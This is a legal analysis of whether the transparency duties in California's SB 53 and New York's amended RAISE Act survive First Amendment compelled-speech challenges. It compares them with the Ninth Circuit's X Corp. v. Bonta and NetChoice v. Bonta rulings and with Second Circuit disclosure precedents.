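The state sets the topics a framework must cover, and the developer sets the thresholds, chooses the tests and writes the text. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, told colleagues that companies would be "defining their own safety protocols", according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025). Her committee's September analysis went further, describing a duty to explain "whether and how" a developer manages catastrophic risks. On that reading, a company could admit that it does very little about a topic and still comply with that duty.

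This freedom removes one of the faults the Supreme Court found in *NIFLA*, where California had dictated the exact words of a notice. But it also means the developer must write its own views on subjects the state has chosen. A company that thinks a model escaping human control is science fiction can write that it considers the risk remote, but it cannot leave the topic out. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators not to make businesses adopt the government's framing of contested issues. SB 53 arguably makes them do so by defining catastrophic risk and building most of the framework around that definition.

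How exposed each item is depends largely on what kind of statement it requires.

| What the developer must publish | Kind of statement |
|---|---|
| Website, contact channel, release date, languages, types of output | Fact about the product |
| Intended uses and restrictions on use | Fact about the product |
| Approach to standards, third parties, updates, cybersecurity, incidents and governance | Description of an existing practice |
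| Extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and other steps under the framework | Description of an existing practice |
| Thresholds, mitigations, review before release, risks from in-house use | Description of a practice that contains judgments about risk |
| Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and their results | Forecast and judgment about risk |
| Justification for changing the framework | Usually a judgment about risk |

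The product facts are similar to a product label and would probably survive Zauderer review. The practices are harder to classify, because a company that has a cybersecurity plan for its model weights only has to report it, while a company without one would have to make a plan before it could describe it.

California and a challenger would argue most about the thresholds. The state could describe a threshold as a practice the company follows and the law makes it disclose. A challenger would answer that a threshold expresses a view about how much danger is acceptable. Both descriptions are accurate, and a judge's choice between them could decide whether the lenient test applies.

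The risk summaries are the item most exposed to a First Amendment challenge. Like the climate-risk reports that California requires of large companies, they describe future harms that may never happen. They are also harder to classify as commercial speech than a list of supported languages, which helps customers choose a model. A summary of whether the model could help someone make a pathogen mainly serves the public. SB 53's findings mention consumer protection, but they focus much more on public trust and public safety.

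Earlier drafts of SB 53 would have required developers to state more opinions. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the July bill would have made a developer explain why it decided to release a model that could pose a catastrophic risk. The committee's amendments added a duty to give the reasoning behind conclusions about thresholds. The final text requires neither explanation. It also replaced a requirement for "specific detail" in the safety document with one to describe the developer's approach. These changes made the law less vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge, although their stated purpose was to satisfy opponents who worried about burdens and the disclosure of secrets.

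A late change to the bill's findings may have weakened the state's defense. The July findings referred to "growing evidence" that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks, but the final act refers to "concern" that such systems could have dangerous capabilities. Under *NIFLA*, California must show that the harm it wants to prevent is more than hypothetical, and "concern" is weaker support. The state could still rely on the committee's analyses, which describe, for example, an MIT classroom exercise in which students used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. But a challenger could quote the same analyses, because they acknowledge "considerable disagreement among experts" about the danger from rogue or deceptive AI. If scientific disagreement makes a disclosure controversial, that passage would help the challenger show that SB 53's disclosures are controversial.

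### Five passages from Google and OpenAI

Actual safety documents mix these kinds of statements. The committee's July analysis quotes Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini. The companies wrote these cards voluntarily before SB 53 became law, but a large developer can now use such a document as its transparency report.

| Passage | Developer | Kind of statement |
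|---|---|---|
| The model "has passed our early warning alert threshold" for cyberattacks | Google | Fact about the product |
| The critical level means cutting the cost of major attacks by "an order of magnitude or more" | Google | Description of an existing practice |
| Revisions "in the next few months" could reach that level | Google | Forecast |
| Models are very close to the point where they could "meaningfully help novices" make known biological threats | OpenAI | Judgment about risk |
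| OpenAI expects models to "cross this threshold in the near future" | OpenAI | Forecast |

Only the first two passages would have a good chance of counting as purely factual, and even they depend on Google's opinions. Anyone with the test results can check whether Gemini passed the alert threshold. But Google set that threshold at the point where it thought a more dangerous model might soon follow, so the result means little to a reader without that forecast.

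OpenAI's statement about novices is based on the results of several biology evaluations. The scores are facts, but whether they amount to "meaningful" help is a judgment that another laboratory might not share. SB 53 requires a summary of the risk assessment as well as its results, so a table of scores alone might not be enough.

California can reasonably reply that the law only requires OpenAI to summarize whatever conclusion it reached, and that it is a fact that OpenAI reached it. But this reasoning would treat almost any opinion as a fact once someone had written it down, so a court worried about compelled opinions is unlikely to accept it without some limit.

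### Why voluntary publication only partly helps

SB 53's defenders can point out that leading developers were already publishing such documents voluntarily. The California Legislature recorded this in its findings, calling the creation and publication of frameworks "an industry best practice". In its letter of support, Anthropic cited its own Responsible Scaling Policy and said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had taken similar approaches.

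This helps the state in two ways. The duty looks less burdensome, which counts under Zauderer review, because a company that already publishes a system card has little more to write. The duty also looks more like disclosure of an existing policy. Sokhansanj and Arnold explain that in the social media case, the Ninth Circuit suggested that a state could require companies to disclose their existing content moderation policies, even though it blocked the reports at issue. A framework that a company already uses fits that suggestion fairly well.

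The largest developers already publish voluntarily, which also gives them little reason to sue, but it does not make compulsion lawful. A newspaper that prints a weather forecast every morning could still object to a law ordering it to print one. SB 53 takes away a developer's freedom to stop publishing, drop a topic or change its framework without explaining why, and it adds penalties. Developers that never chose to publish would have the strongest claim, and the legislature wrote the law partly for them, since it found that not all developers provide consistent and sufficient reports.

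A challenger could use the voluntary documents against the state by arguing that it need not compel information the market already produces. The best answer, from Anthropic's letter, is that competition could push laboratories to cut back their safety and disclosure programs as models grow more powerful. That is a plausible reason for a legal minimum, but it too is a prediction, and the state would need evidence for it under any test stricter than rational basis review.

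### Supporters, opponents and lawsuits

Anthropic is the only frontier developer on the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September list of supporters and opponents. Shen and Lim, in *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, write that AI companies are divided over the law and that even Anthropic would prefer a consistent federal approach.

Trade groups led the opposition. Chamber of Progress, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Consumer Technology Association opposed the bill outright, while the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association opposed it unless legislators amended it. Some of these positions may have been out of date, because the last major amendments had appeared only days before.

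NetChoice, a technology trade association that often challenges state internet laws in court, did not mention SB 53 in its main request for vetoes in 2025. *One Big Beautiful Veto Request* (Lilly, 2025), a letter written to Newsom on the day he signed SB 53, objected to five other bills, most of them on First Amendment grounds, and described two as "more of the same" after SB 1047. NetChoice may have thought SB 53 was lawful, but it may instead have thought the law was harmless or certain to pass, so its silence is weak evidence that the law is safe from legal challenge.

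No developer appears to have sued over SB 53 as of July 2026. That month, Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* described an indirect threat to the law. xAI, now called SpaceXAI, is challenging AB 2013, California's law on disclosing training data. If the Ninth Circuit applies strict scrutiny to those disclosures, a developer could cite the ruling as precedent against SB 53.

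## The RAISE Act before and after its amendment

New York's first version of the RAISE Act banned the release of dangerous models, and an amendment removed that ban. Comparing the two versions is the closest available test of how a shift towards disclosure affects a law's exposure to First Amendment challenges. The test is imperfect because the amendment also changed many other things, and because courts had no real chance to rule on the first version, which was nominally in force for only about a week in March 2026 before Hochul signed the amendment.

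The second version was a compromise between Governor Hochul and the bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, that adopted much of California's text and kept several of New York's own provisions. Hochul had reportedly threatened to replace the whole bill with California's text or veto it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). In the signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), she said the changes would make developers publish frameworks "with standardized criteria". As in California, the stated reasons did not concern free speech.

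### The version of June 2025

The text that both houses passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), applied to companies that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing power for such models. Before deploying a model, a company had to write and implement a safety and security protocol, publish a redacted copy, and put "appropriate safeguards" in place. It also had to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests.

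Under the ban, which was one sentence long, a large developer had to hold back any frontier model whose deployment would pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, caused either by a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or by a model's conduct that involved no meaningful human intervention and would be a serious crime if a person did it. Deployment included the developer's own use of the model, except for training, evaluation and legal compliance.

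The Attorney General could seek an injunction as well as penalties, so a judge could have ordered a company not to publish its model weights. If weights are speech, that order would have been a prior restraint, as would a similar order under SB 1047.

Under one clause, harm inflicted by another person counted against the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable, and better design, security or safety procedures could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. New York could have used this clause to answer the objection about model outputs, by arguing that the ban targeted careless design and not the information a model gave.

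Some accounts of the original act describe duties it did not contain. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm bulletin, lists a yearly outside audit with a published report and a section protecting employees who raise safety concerns. Davis Wright Tremaine also lists the audit. The version that passed has neither, although the bill's first print, from March 2025, did have a section on employees. The mistake affects the comparison between the original and amended acts because dropping a published audit report would have reduced the amount of compelled speech, and the amendment dropped no such report.

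### What changed

The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes its definitions of a frontier model and catastrophic risk from California's SB 53. It also copies SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold for a large frontier developer.

| Duty of the largest developers | June 2025 version | Amended act |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Yes | No |
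| Adopt safeguards | "Appropriate" ones | Those in the developer's own framework |
| Keep test records that outsiders could use to repeat the tests | Yes | No |
| Publish a safety document | Yes | Yes, on ten listed topics |
| Show officials a nearly complete copy of it on request | Yes | No |
| Publish a report with each new model | No | Yes |
| Publish reasons for redactions and for material changes | No | Yes |
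| Report serious incidents to the state | Yes | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risk from in-house use | No | Yes, normally every three months |
| File a statement of ownership and contacts | No | Yes, at least every two years |

Law firms disagree about how much the amendment changed the act's transparency requirements. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says the core requirements "remain largely intact", while Cooley says the report on each new model had no counterpart in the original. The texts support Cooley. The original required one public document about safety. The amended act requires that document, a report whenever a developer releases a new or substantially modified model, and explanations of what the developer changed or left out.

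The original RAISE Act set maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a repeat violation. The amendment cut these to $1 million and $3 million. For the smallest company that counts as a large frontier developer, $3 million is 0.6 percent of a year's revenue. Lower penalties give a company less reason to challenge the act, but they don't change which First Amendment test applies.

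### One objection removed, another enlarged

The amendment removed the release ban, so a developer can no longer argue that New York forbids it from publishing a model because of what the model might do. The amended statute also no longer provides for injunctions, although it preserves remedies available under other laws.

A narrower restriction on release replaced the ban. No large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing. The statement consists mostly of names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the act gives officials no express power to reject a filing because they dislike the model. So even if model weights are speech, the requirement is only weakly comparable to making publishers register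 before they print. But the statement must also contain "all the information required by the office", and if officials used those words to demand safety information before a release, the duty to file would look more like a licensing requirement.

The amendment also compelled more speech. Some of it, such as summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and justifications for changing a framework, is the kind courts are least likely to treat as purely factual. The protocol required by the original act also contained judgments, since it had to describe how the developer tested for unreasonable risk, but the original act did not require the developer to publish its conclusions about each model.

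New York's wording is also more demanding than California's. SB 53 requires a developer to say how it "approaches" ten topics, while New York's amended act requires a framework that "describes in detail" how the developer "handles" them. The topics are identical, and Morrison Foerster calls the frameworks identical too, but a company that satisfied California's law with a few general paragraphs could still breach New York's.

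In one way the amended act compels less. The original defined a protocol as a document describing "reasonable" protections that would "appropriately reduce" the risk of critical harm. A company that thought such harm was far-fetched would still have had to publish a plan to reduce it, and the plan would have had to satisfy the Attorney General. The framework required by the amended act has no such minimum standard, so the company can say what it actually does and thinks. That makes the duty easier to defend as disclosure of an existing policy.

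The amendment also changed who must speak. The original act counted a model trained from scratch as a frontier model only if its computing power cost more than $100 million. The amended act drops the cost test, so any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish the basic report on it, and falling computing prices will bring in more companies. The heavier duties depend on a revenue threshold, which a challenger could argue is poorly tailored because a well-funded laboratory with few sales need not publish a framework, even though its model may be as dangerous as a large company's. Courts applying strict scrutiny often treat such gaps as a sign that the law does not really serve its stated purpose.

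The amendment also broadened the ban on false statements. The original act barred a company from knowingly making false or materially misleading statements in or about its required documents. The amended act bars any frontier developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, wherever the statement appears and whether or not the developer knows it is false. The ban could cover a chief executive's newspaper article. States have wide power to regulate misleading commercial speech, but an article about the future of AI may not be commercial speech. As in California, the good-faith exemption removes most of the danger to protected speech, and only large frontier developers face penalties.

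New York had therefore compelled speech even before the amendment. The amendment almost entirely removed the objection about restricting models, but it strengthened the objection about compelled speech and exposed more of the law to it. Under the original act, a court could have struck down the duty to publish a protocol and left the release ban, the test records and the safeguards in force. Under the amended act, most of the duties are to publish or report.

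### The regulator's power to write rules

The amended act gives responsibility for the law to a new office in the Department of Financial Services (DFS), the state's regulator of banks and insurers. The office, called DIGIT (the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust), can adopt whatever rules it needs to implement the act. It may also consider "additional reporting or publication requirements", such as requiring developers to send it their frameworks or more information after an incident. Cooley and Davis Wright Tremaine both point out that California gave no comparable general power to the agency that administers SB 53.

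The office could make the act more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge by issuing a rule, without any vote in the legislature. At present a developer chooses its own thresholds and wording. If the office required every framework to rate the chance of a catastrophe on a state scale, developers would have to make a forecast in the state's terms. A required standard paragraph on the danger of losing control of AI would dictate a message, which counted against California in *NIFLA*. Governor Hochul has asked for standardized criteria, which would be a step in that direction.

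Rules could also make the act easier to defend. The legislature's findings call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective disclosures", and the office could make the required risk summary more objective by interpreting it as a list of the tests a company ran, the scores, and the company's own pass mark. The summary would then be closer to a product label. While making the rule, the office could also collect the evidence of real harm that *NIFLA* requires. If a court still struck down a rule, the statute would remain.

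The office does not appear to have proposed any rules by late November 2026, but it has set up registration and reporting procedures. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that the state opened its registration portal on 10 November. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026), DFS has issued guidance telling large developers to register by 1 January 2027 and to file summaries of in-house risk within 30 days of the end of each quarter. These instructions set deadlines but do not specify what companies must say.

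Officials can also influence a framework's content without issuing a rule. A new state-sponsored research centre at Binghamton University will work with DIGIT to review companies' frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The centre may lawfully criticise a framework, since the government may express its own views, but a threat to punish a company for declining to rewrite its framework might be unlawful. The Supreme Court drew that distinction in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), when it unanimously allowed the NRA to sue a former head of DFS on the claim that she had pressured insurers to cut ties with the group because of its advocacy.

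Conduct duties may also return. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026) reported in September that Hochul was exploring ways to build on the act. In *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, Spangler (2026) reported that she said the state could require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch". A shutdown duty as narrow as the one in SB 1047's final version would leave New York with a safety rule even if courts struck down the publication duties.

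### How New York's federal courts review compelled disclosure

A challenge to the RAISE Act in federal court in New York would go on appeal to the Second Circuit, which need not follow Ninth Circuit rulings on California's laws. The Second Circuit has long applied Zauderer review to disclosure requirements unrelated to deceptive advertising.

The leading case is *National Electrical Manufacturers Association v. Sorrell* (2001). Vermont required labels on lamps containing mercury, telling buyers about the mercury and how to dispose of it. The state wanted to reduce mercury in the environment, not to correct any deception by manufacturers, and the Second Circuit held that a reasonable link between the label and that aim was enough. In *New York State Restaurant Association v. New York City Board of Health* (2009), the court applied the same approach and upheld a rule requiring chain restaurants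 to post calorie counts. New York can use both cases to argue that protecting the public from catastrophe is an acceptable reason to require a disclosure.

The state still has to identify a harm. In *International Dairy Foods Association v. Amestoy* (1996), the Second Circuit blocked a Vermont law that required labels on milk from cows treated with a synthetic growth hormone. Vermont had not claimed that the milk was unsafe. It relied on consumers' wish to know, which the court considered too weak an interest. The later decisions confine *Amestoy* to laws that serve only consumer curiosity. A challenger could still quote the RAISE Act's finding that the legislature intended "to create more transparency", but New York could respond that the same sentence connects transparency to collective safety.

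Subject matter also limits the lenient test. In *Safelite Group v. Jepsen* (2014), the Second Circuit applied intermediate scrutiny to a Connecticut law that in some cases made a car-glass company tell customers about a competitor, because the disclosure did not concern the company's own products or services. The RAISE Act avoids that problem because a developer reports on its own models and precautions. It is harder to say whether a public account of catastrophic risk counts as commercial speech at all, and the cases on lamp labels and calorie counts don't help much with that question.

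Two recent cases against Letitia James, the state's Attorney General, involve disclosures at opposite ends of the range. *National Retail Federation v. James* concerned a New York law that requires stores to display the sentence "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data" when they set individual prices that way. The retailers argued that the notice was misleading and would alarm shoppers about a practice that often produces discounts. In October 2025 Judge Jed Rakoff applied Zauderer review and dismissed the suit, because the sentence was true and uncontroversial in the legal sense, even if retailers disliked what customers might infer from it.

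That ruling supports the simple parts of the RAISE Act's transparency report, such as release dates and restrictions on use. It gives less support to the risk summaries, because the pricing notice is one fixed sentence that is either true or false of a given price, and a retailer can display it without having an opinion about algorithms.

*X Corp. v. James* is closer to the harder parts of the RAISE Act. New York's Stop Hiding Hate Act makes large social media companies report to the Attorney General on how they moderate categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. X sued in June 2025, arguing that the law forces it to speak on contested subjects and copies provisions that the Ninth Circuit had already blocked in California. Both New York laws make a company explain its policies under headings chosen by the state. A victory for X would help an AI developer most if the court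 objected to the state choosing the headings. It would help much less if the court objected to the law being used to pressure platforms over their users' lawful speech, because a framework about bioweapons and loss of control does not create that kind of pressure.

### The federal executive order

The federal government has adopted the compelled speech argument too. On 11 December 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the original RAISE Act, President Trump issued the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. It required the Commerce Department to publish a list of burdensome state AI laws within 90 days, including laws that may compel AI developers to disclose or report information in a way that would violate the First Amendment. It also required the Attorney General to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

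The order does not call every disclosure law unconstitutional, and it does not name the RAISE Act or SB 53. Davis Wright Tremaine suggested soon afterwards that the government might challenge the RAISE Act's framework duty as compelled speech that forces developers to adopt a state's "ideological" safety standards. That argument fits the original act better than the amended one, because only the original required protections that met a standard set by the state.

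The administration's position also leaves room for some disclosure rules. The same order told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. Congress can override state law, and an agency sometimes can, but neither can authorize compelled speech that the First Amendment forbids. If the First Amendment bars New York from making a developer summarize its catastrophic risks, it also bars a federal agency from doing so. If the government won the speech argument against New York, it would make the federal standard harder to defend.

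An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so its effect depends on how the departments act on it. In its bulletin on the March 2026 amendment, Davis Wright Tremaine still described a federal challenge as a possibility and said the New York and California laws "could be prime targets". By then the White House was also asking Congress to override state AI laws, including those that regulate AI development. Cooley advised companies to keep complying with both states' laws until Congress or a court acted. In late November the National Law Review was still telling developers to prepare for 1 January 2027, which suggests no court had blocked the act.

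If the Justice Department does sue, free speech may not be its main argument. The right against compelled speech belongs to the developers, and it is unclear whether the federal government could sue to enforce it for them. It could more easily support a developer's own case. The department could more naturally claim that conflicting state rules burden interstate commerce, but New York weakened that claim by copying so much of SB 53. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) says that the New York, California and Illinois laws together have created "a de facto national standard" for reporting on safety and critical incidents. James announced the enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, and it will lead her office's enforcement of the RAISE Act. Its first action against a developer could prompt the speech challenge that no company has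 yet had much reason to bring.

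## X Corp. v. Bonta and NetChoice v. Bonta: reports that social media and online services were made to write

Opponents of compelled AI safety reports would probably first cite two Ninth Circuit rulings from August and September 2024. In each, the same three judges blocked a California law that made technology companies write reports. The reports in *NetChoice v. Bonta* covered the risks that online services pose to children, and those in *X Corp. v. Bonta* covered how social media platforms handle controversial posts. The rulings guide the federal trial judges in California who would hear a challenge to SB 53.

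Both cases were facial challenges, which ask a court to block a provision for everyone, not just the challenger. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court held that such a challenger must show that a provision's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. That is usually hard because one provision may affect a social network and a ticket seller differently. The Ninth Circuit allowed both challenges because each report raised the same free speech question for every company that had to write it.

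### AB 587: how a platform defines hate speech

In 2022, California enacted AB 587, which required social media companies with yearly revenue of at least $100 million to post their terms of service and send the Attorney General a report twice a year. According to the Attorney General's *AB 587* web page, the office must put every report in a searchable public database, and violations can cost a company up to $15,000 a day.

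Some of the report was routine, such as a copy of the current terms. But a company also had to state whether its terms defined six categories of content and, if so, how:

- hate speech or racism;
- extremism or radicalization;
- disinformation or misinformation;
- harassment;
- foreign political interference;
- distribution of controlled substances.

The company had to describe any existing policies on these categories. It also had to count the posts it had flagged in each, including how many it removed and how many people saw them before it acted.

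X, formerly Twitter, sued in September 2023. Judge William Shubb refused to block the law that December. He conceded that the reports did not fit the usual definition of commercial speech very well, but he applied Zauderer review, as two federal appeals courts had done for social media laws in Texas and Florida. He considered the reports factual and uncontroversial because a company only had to identify policies it already had.

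The Ninth Circuit reversed. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, Judge Milan Smith (2024) explained why the reports were not commercial speech. They did not propose a transaction, and although the court had sometimes extended the category to sales solicitations, contract negotiations and product warnings in shops, all of these give a customer information about a deal. The AB 587 reports went beyond that by expressing a view on whether a platform should define and ban certain kinds of content.

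Smith also applied three factors courts consider in close cases, from *Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products* (1983): whether the speech is an advertisement, whether it refers to a particular product, and whether the speaker has an economic motive. The reports were not advertisements, and platforms had no economic motive for what they wrote in them.

California argued that AB 587 was only a transparency measure. Smith asked, "transparency into what?" A report might reveal whether a platform treated posts about election fraud as misinformation, or rhetoric from campus protests as hate speech. In his view, a company's beliefs on such questions do not become commercial speech when it writes them into a policy. Otherwise, he warned, a state could make a company disclose its managers' political affiliations and call that commercial speech because some customers might want to know.

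Strict scrutiny therefore applied, and California did not argue that the law could survive it. Smith suggested two narrower ways to inform users, though he did not say that either would be lawful. A company could say whether it moderated a category without having to define it, or disclose a sample of removed posts without explaining why it removed them.

Sokhansanj and Arnold's reading, that a state may be able to require disclosure of existing moderation policies, needs qualifying. Smith wrote that existing terms and policies "may be commercial speech", and he distinguished them from a company's opinions about those policies and its reasons for them. But one of the provisions he blocked required only "any existing policies" on the six categories. California stressed that a company without a policy could say so. Smith thought this made little difference, because even a decision not to define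 hate speech reveals an opinion on a contested issue. The duties that the injunction did not cover named no categories. They included publishing the terms of service and describing how software enforces them, and the court did not decide whether those duties were constitutional.

The parties settled in February 2025. California conceded that the three blocked provisions violate the First Amendment and agreed to pay X almost $350,000 in legal fees, according to Courthouse News' *X Corp., California reach agreement in free speech case* (2025). The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit reports that the trial court made the injunction permanent in March. The rest of AB 587 remains in force. But Eric Goldman, a law professor and longtime critic of such laws, argues in *California AG Abandons Key Parts of California’s Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law* that the surviving duty to describe moderation practices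 is also unconstitutional. He expects companies to water down what they disclose.

### The Design Code: how a service might harm children

In 2022, California's legislature unanimously passed the Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, which covers online services that people under 18 are likely to use. Before offering a new service, a business had to write a Data Protection Impact Assessment, a report on how its data practices might harm children. The report had to address eight questions, such as whether the design could expose children to "harmful, or potentially harmful, content" and whether targeted advertising could harm them. If the business found a risk, it had to write a plan, with a timeline, to reduce or eliminate the risk before children used the service. The Attorney General could demand a copy of the report, but the reports were not public.

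NetChoice sued, and in September 2023 Judge Beth Labson Freeman blocked the entire act. She found it hard to tell whether the act regulated only commercial speech, so she assumed that the *Central Hudson* test applied. She concluded that the report requirement would probably fail even that test.

On appeal in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, Judge Smith (2024) agreed with her about the reports but had no doubt that strict scrutiny applied. The requirement compelled speech because a business had to give its opinion on potential harm to children. California called the reports incidental to its rules on handling data. Smith answered that a state cannot protect a speech requirement from challenge by bundling it with rules about conduct. The First Amendment also applied even if the reports were kept confidential.

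Smith also objected that the act made businesses into "censors for the State". California claimed that a company could assess the risk without saying what material was harmful. It gave the example of a student who researches eating disorders for a school project and then sees more content on the subject because the service has profiled the student. Smith pointed out that a business can't know whether this is a risk until it has decided which content about eating disorders is harmful, and that it can't reduce the risk without deciding what to block.

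These opinions were not commercial speech, because they concerned harms unrelated to a transaction, including harms from what other people said. Earning money from a service does not make a company's opinions about it commercial. Smith applied strict scrutiny because the act compelled speech about controversial issues and enlisted private companies to censor speech based on its content.

Smith then named less restrictive ways for California to protect children:

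- encouraging companies to offer voluntary content filters or application blockers;
- teaching children and parents to use those tools;
- relying on existing criminal laws;
- requiring disclosures about data practices and product designs, defined without reference to the content children might see.

The Institute for Law, Innovation & Technology had warned the court that a ruling against these reports would threaten risk assessments under other laws. Smith called that concern misguided. He contrasted the Design Code with California's main privacy law, which makes large data businesses disclose figures such as the number of deletion requests they receive. He wrote that requiring businesses to measure and disclose certain risks from their services "might not create a problem", but that the Design Code did because it concerned the risk of children seeing "disfavored speech". That passage is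 the most useful in either opinion for a state defending a frontier AI law, although Smith wrote only "might" and had no such requirement before him.

Goldman, who filed a brief in the case, predicted that the ruling would help invalidate risk-assessment requirements in many internet laws, including laws on AI (*Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Key Part of the CA Age-Appropriate Design Code*, 2024).

The panel sent most of the act's other provisions back to Freeman, who blocked the whole act again in March 2025, according to NetChoice's timeline of the case. She did so partly because the act's definition of covered services depends on their content. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026), the same Ninth Circuit panel held that NetChoice had not shown enough to block the act on that ground. It kept the block on some limits on data use and manipulative design, which it found too vague, and noted that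 the report requirement "remains enjoined". The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) thought the act might stay unenforceable for some time if NetChoice renewed its challenge.

The 2026 ruling makes it harder to challenge a frontier AI law as a whole. SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover developers based on computing power and revenue, which are even less related to content than the Design Code's definition is. A developer would probably have to challenge particular duties and show that each one's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones.

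### The case for treating a frontier AI framework the same way

| | AB 587 report | Design Code report | Frontier AI framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject chosen by the state | Six categories of content | Harm to children | Catastrophic risk |
| What the company writes | Definitions, policies and counts of posts | An assessment of risks and a plan to reduce them | Thresholds, methods of assessment and safeguards |
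| Main source of the harm | Users' posts | Mostly content and contact from other people | The company's own model |
| Who can read it | The public | The Attorney General, on request | The public, with redactions |

SB 53 closely resembles the Design Code. Under both laws, the state names a risk and the company must say how it will assess and reduce it. A developer challenging SB 53 would point to the thresholds and, above all, to the risk summaries. Like the Design Code reports, the summaries contain opinions on potential harm, and because they are public, they arguably burden speech more.

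*X Corp.* would support a different argument. Smith objected that AB 587 made companies restate their practices in "language prescribed by the State". SB 53 similarly defines catastrophic risk and lists ten topics that a developer's framework must address. It also requires a developer that changes its framework to publish a justification, and Smith treated a company's reasons for its policies as different in kind from the policies themselves. New York's wording is more demanding than California's and leaves less room for a neutral answer.

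The ruling also weakens California's likely defense that a developer can comply with SB 53 by admitting that it does very little about a topic. California lost after making much the same argument about AB 587, which let a platform report that it had no definition of hate speech.

### The case for treating it differently

The states' best answer is that AB 587 and the Design Code concerned other people's lawful expression, while a frontier AI framework concerns dangers from the developer's own product. SB 53 and the RAISE Act define catastrophic risk by deaths, injuries and property damage. A developer can assess whether its model might attack a power grid or escape its operators' control without judging anyone's opinions.

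This difference matters because compulsory reports pressure the companies that write them. An AEI commentary quotes Goldman's objection, made while AB 587 was still a bill, that by naming categories of content, the state tells platforms to make special decisions about them to please regulators. A state could not order platforms to delete lawful but hateful posts, so it should not be able to get the same result by requiring a report. Frontier AI frameworks also pressure companies, but mostly to do things a state could probably order directly, such as testing models and protecting their weights from theft.

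California and New York would also stress that their laws set no minimum level of safety for a framework, whereas the Design Code required a plan to reduce or eliminate each risk. New York's original RAISE Act, which did set a minimum, was more vulnerable on this point.

The argument is weakest for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, where the danger is what the model tells someone. To assess that risk, a developer has to decide which answers are dangerous, and a common safeguard is to block them. A challenger would compare this to the eating disorder example. The states could reply that the developer is judging its own model's answers, not a stranger's posts, but a court that recognized users' right to receive those answers might not find the difference decisive. The risks from a model acting without human oversight are easier to separate from speech. A court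 worried about censorship could therefore block only the duty to report on weapons risks, because SB 53's severability clause also covers particular applications of a provision.

### Which ruling is harder to distinguish

*X Corp.* looks like a bigger threat to SB 53 than *NetChoice*. The censorship concern was central to *NetChoice*, and a duty to report on a product's dangers largely avoids it. In *X Corp.*, Smith applied strict scrutiny because he found the reports noncommercial and content-based, without deciding whether AB 587 interfered with platforms' editorial judgment. A challenger could make the same two arguments about a risk summary without claiming censorship.

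Much depends on why the AB 587 reports were noncommercial. If the reason was that they contained opinions, then thresholds and risk summaries are in trouble. If it was that the opinions concerned "intensely debated and politically fraught topics", as Smith put it, the states have a better case, because estimating whether a model can help someone make a pathogen is more like judging a product's safety than like defining hate speech. Both ideas appear in his opinion, and he did not say whether either would have been enough alone. The states could add that developers published safety frameworks before any law required them to, which is some evidence of the economic motive that was missing in *X Corp.*

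The same question will matter in New York if courts there find Smith's reasoning persuasive. X's challenge to the state's Stop Hiding Hate Act may show whether they do.

If strict scrutiny did apply, most of the alternatives Smith named in *NetChoice* would be poor substitutes for a frontier AI framework. Parents can install a filter to protect their own child, but people can't use a filter to protect themselves from a pathogen that someone else made with a chatbot's help. His suggestion of a disclosure law limited to practices and designs is harder to answer. California could require developers to publish test scores and security measures but not thresholds and risk summaries, so it would have to show that the public needs more than those facts. Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro offers some support, since its "early warning" result meant little without the forecast behind it.

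## Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez: factual emissions data upheld, climate-risk reports blocked

On 9 November 2026, in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, the Ninth Circuit ruled on another pair of California disclosure laws, which required climate reports. The case is a closer precedent for frontier AI laws than *X Corp.* or *NetChoice* because companies had to write mainly about their own business, not about other people's posts. The court allowed California to make companies report their own emissions. It found that the state probably could not make them report their suppliers' and customers' emissions, or the risks that climate change poses to their business.

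### Two climate laws and one lawsuit

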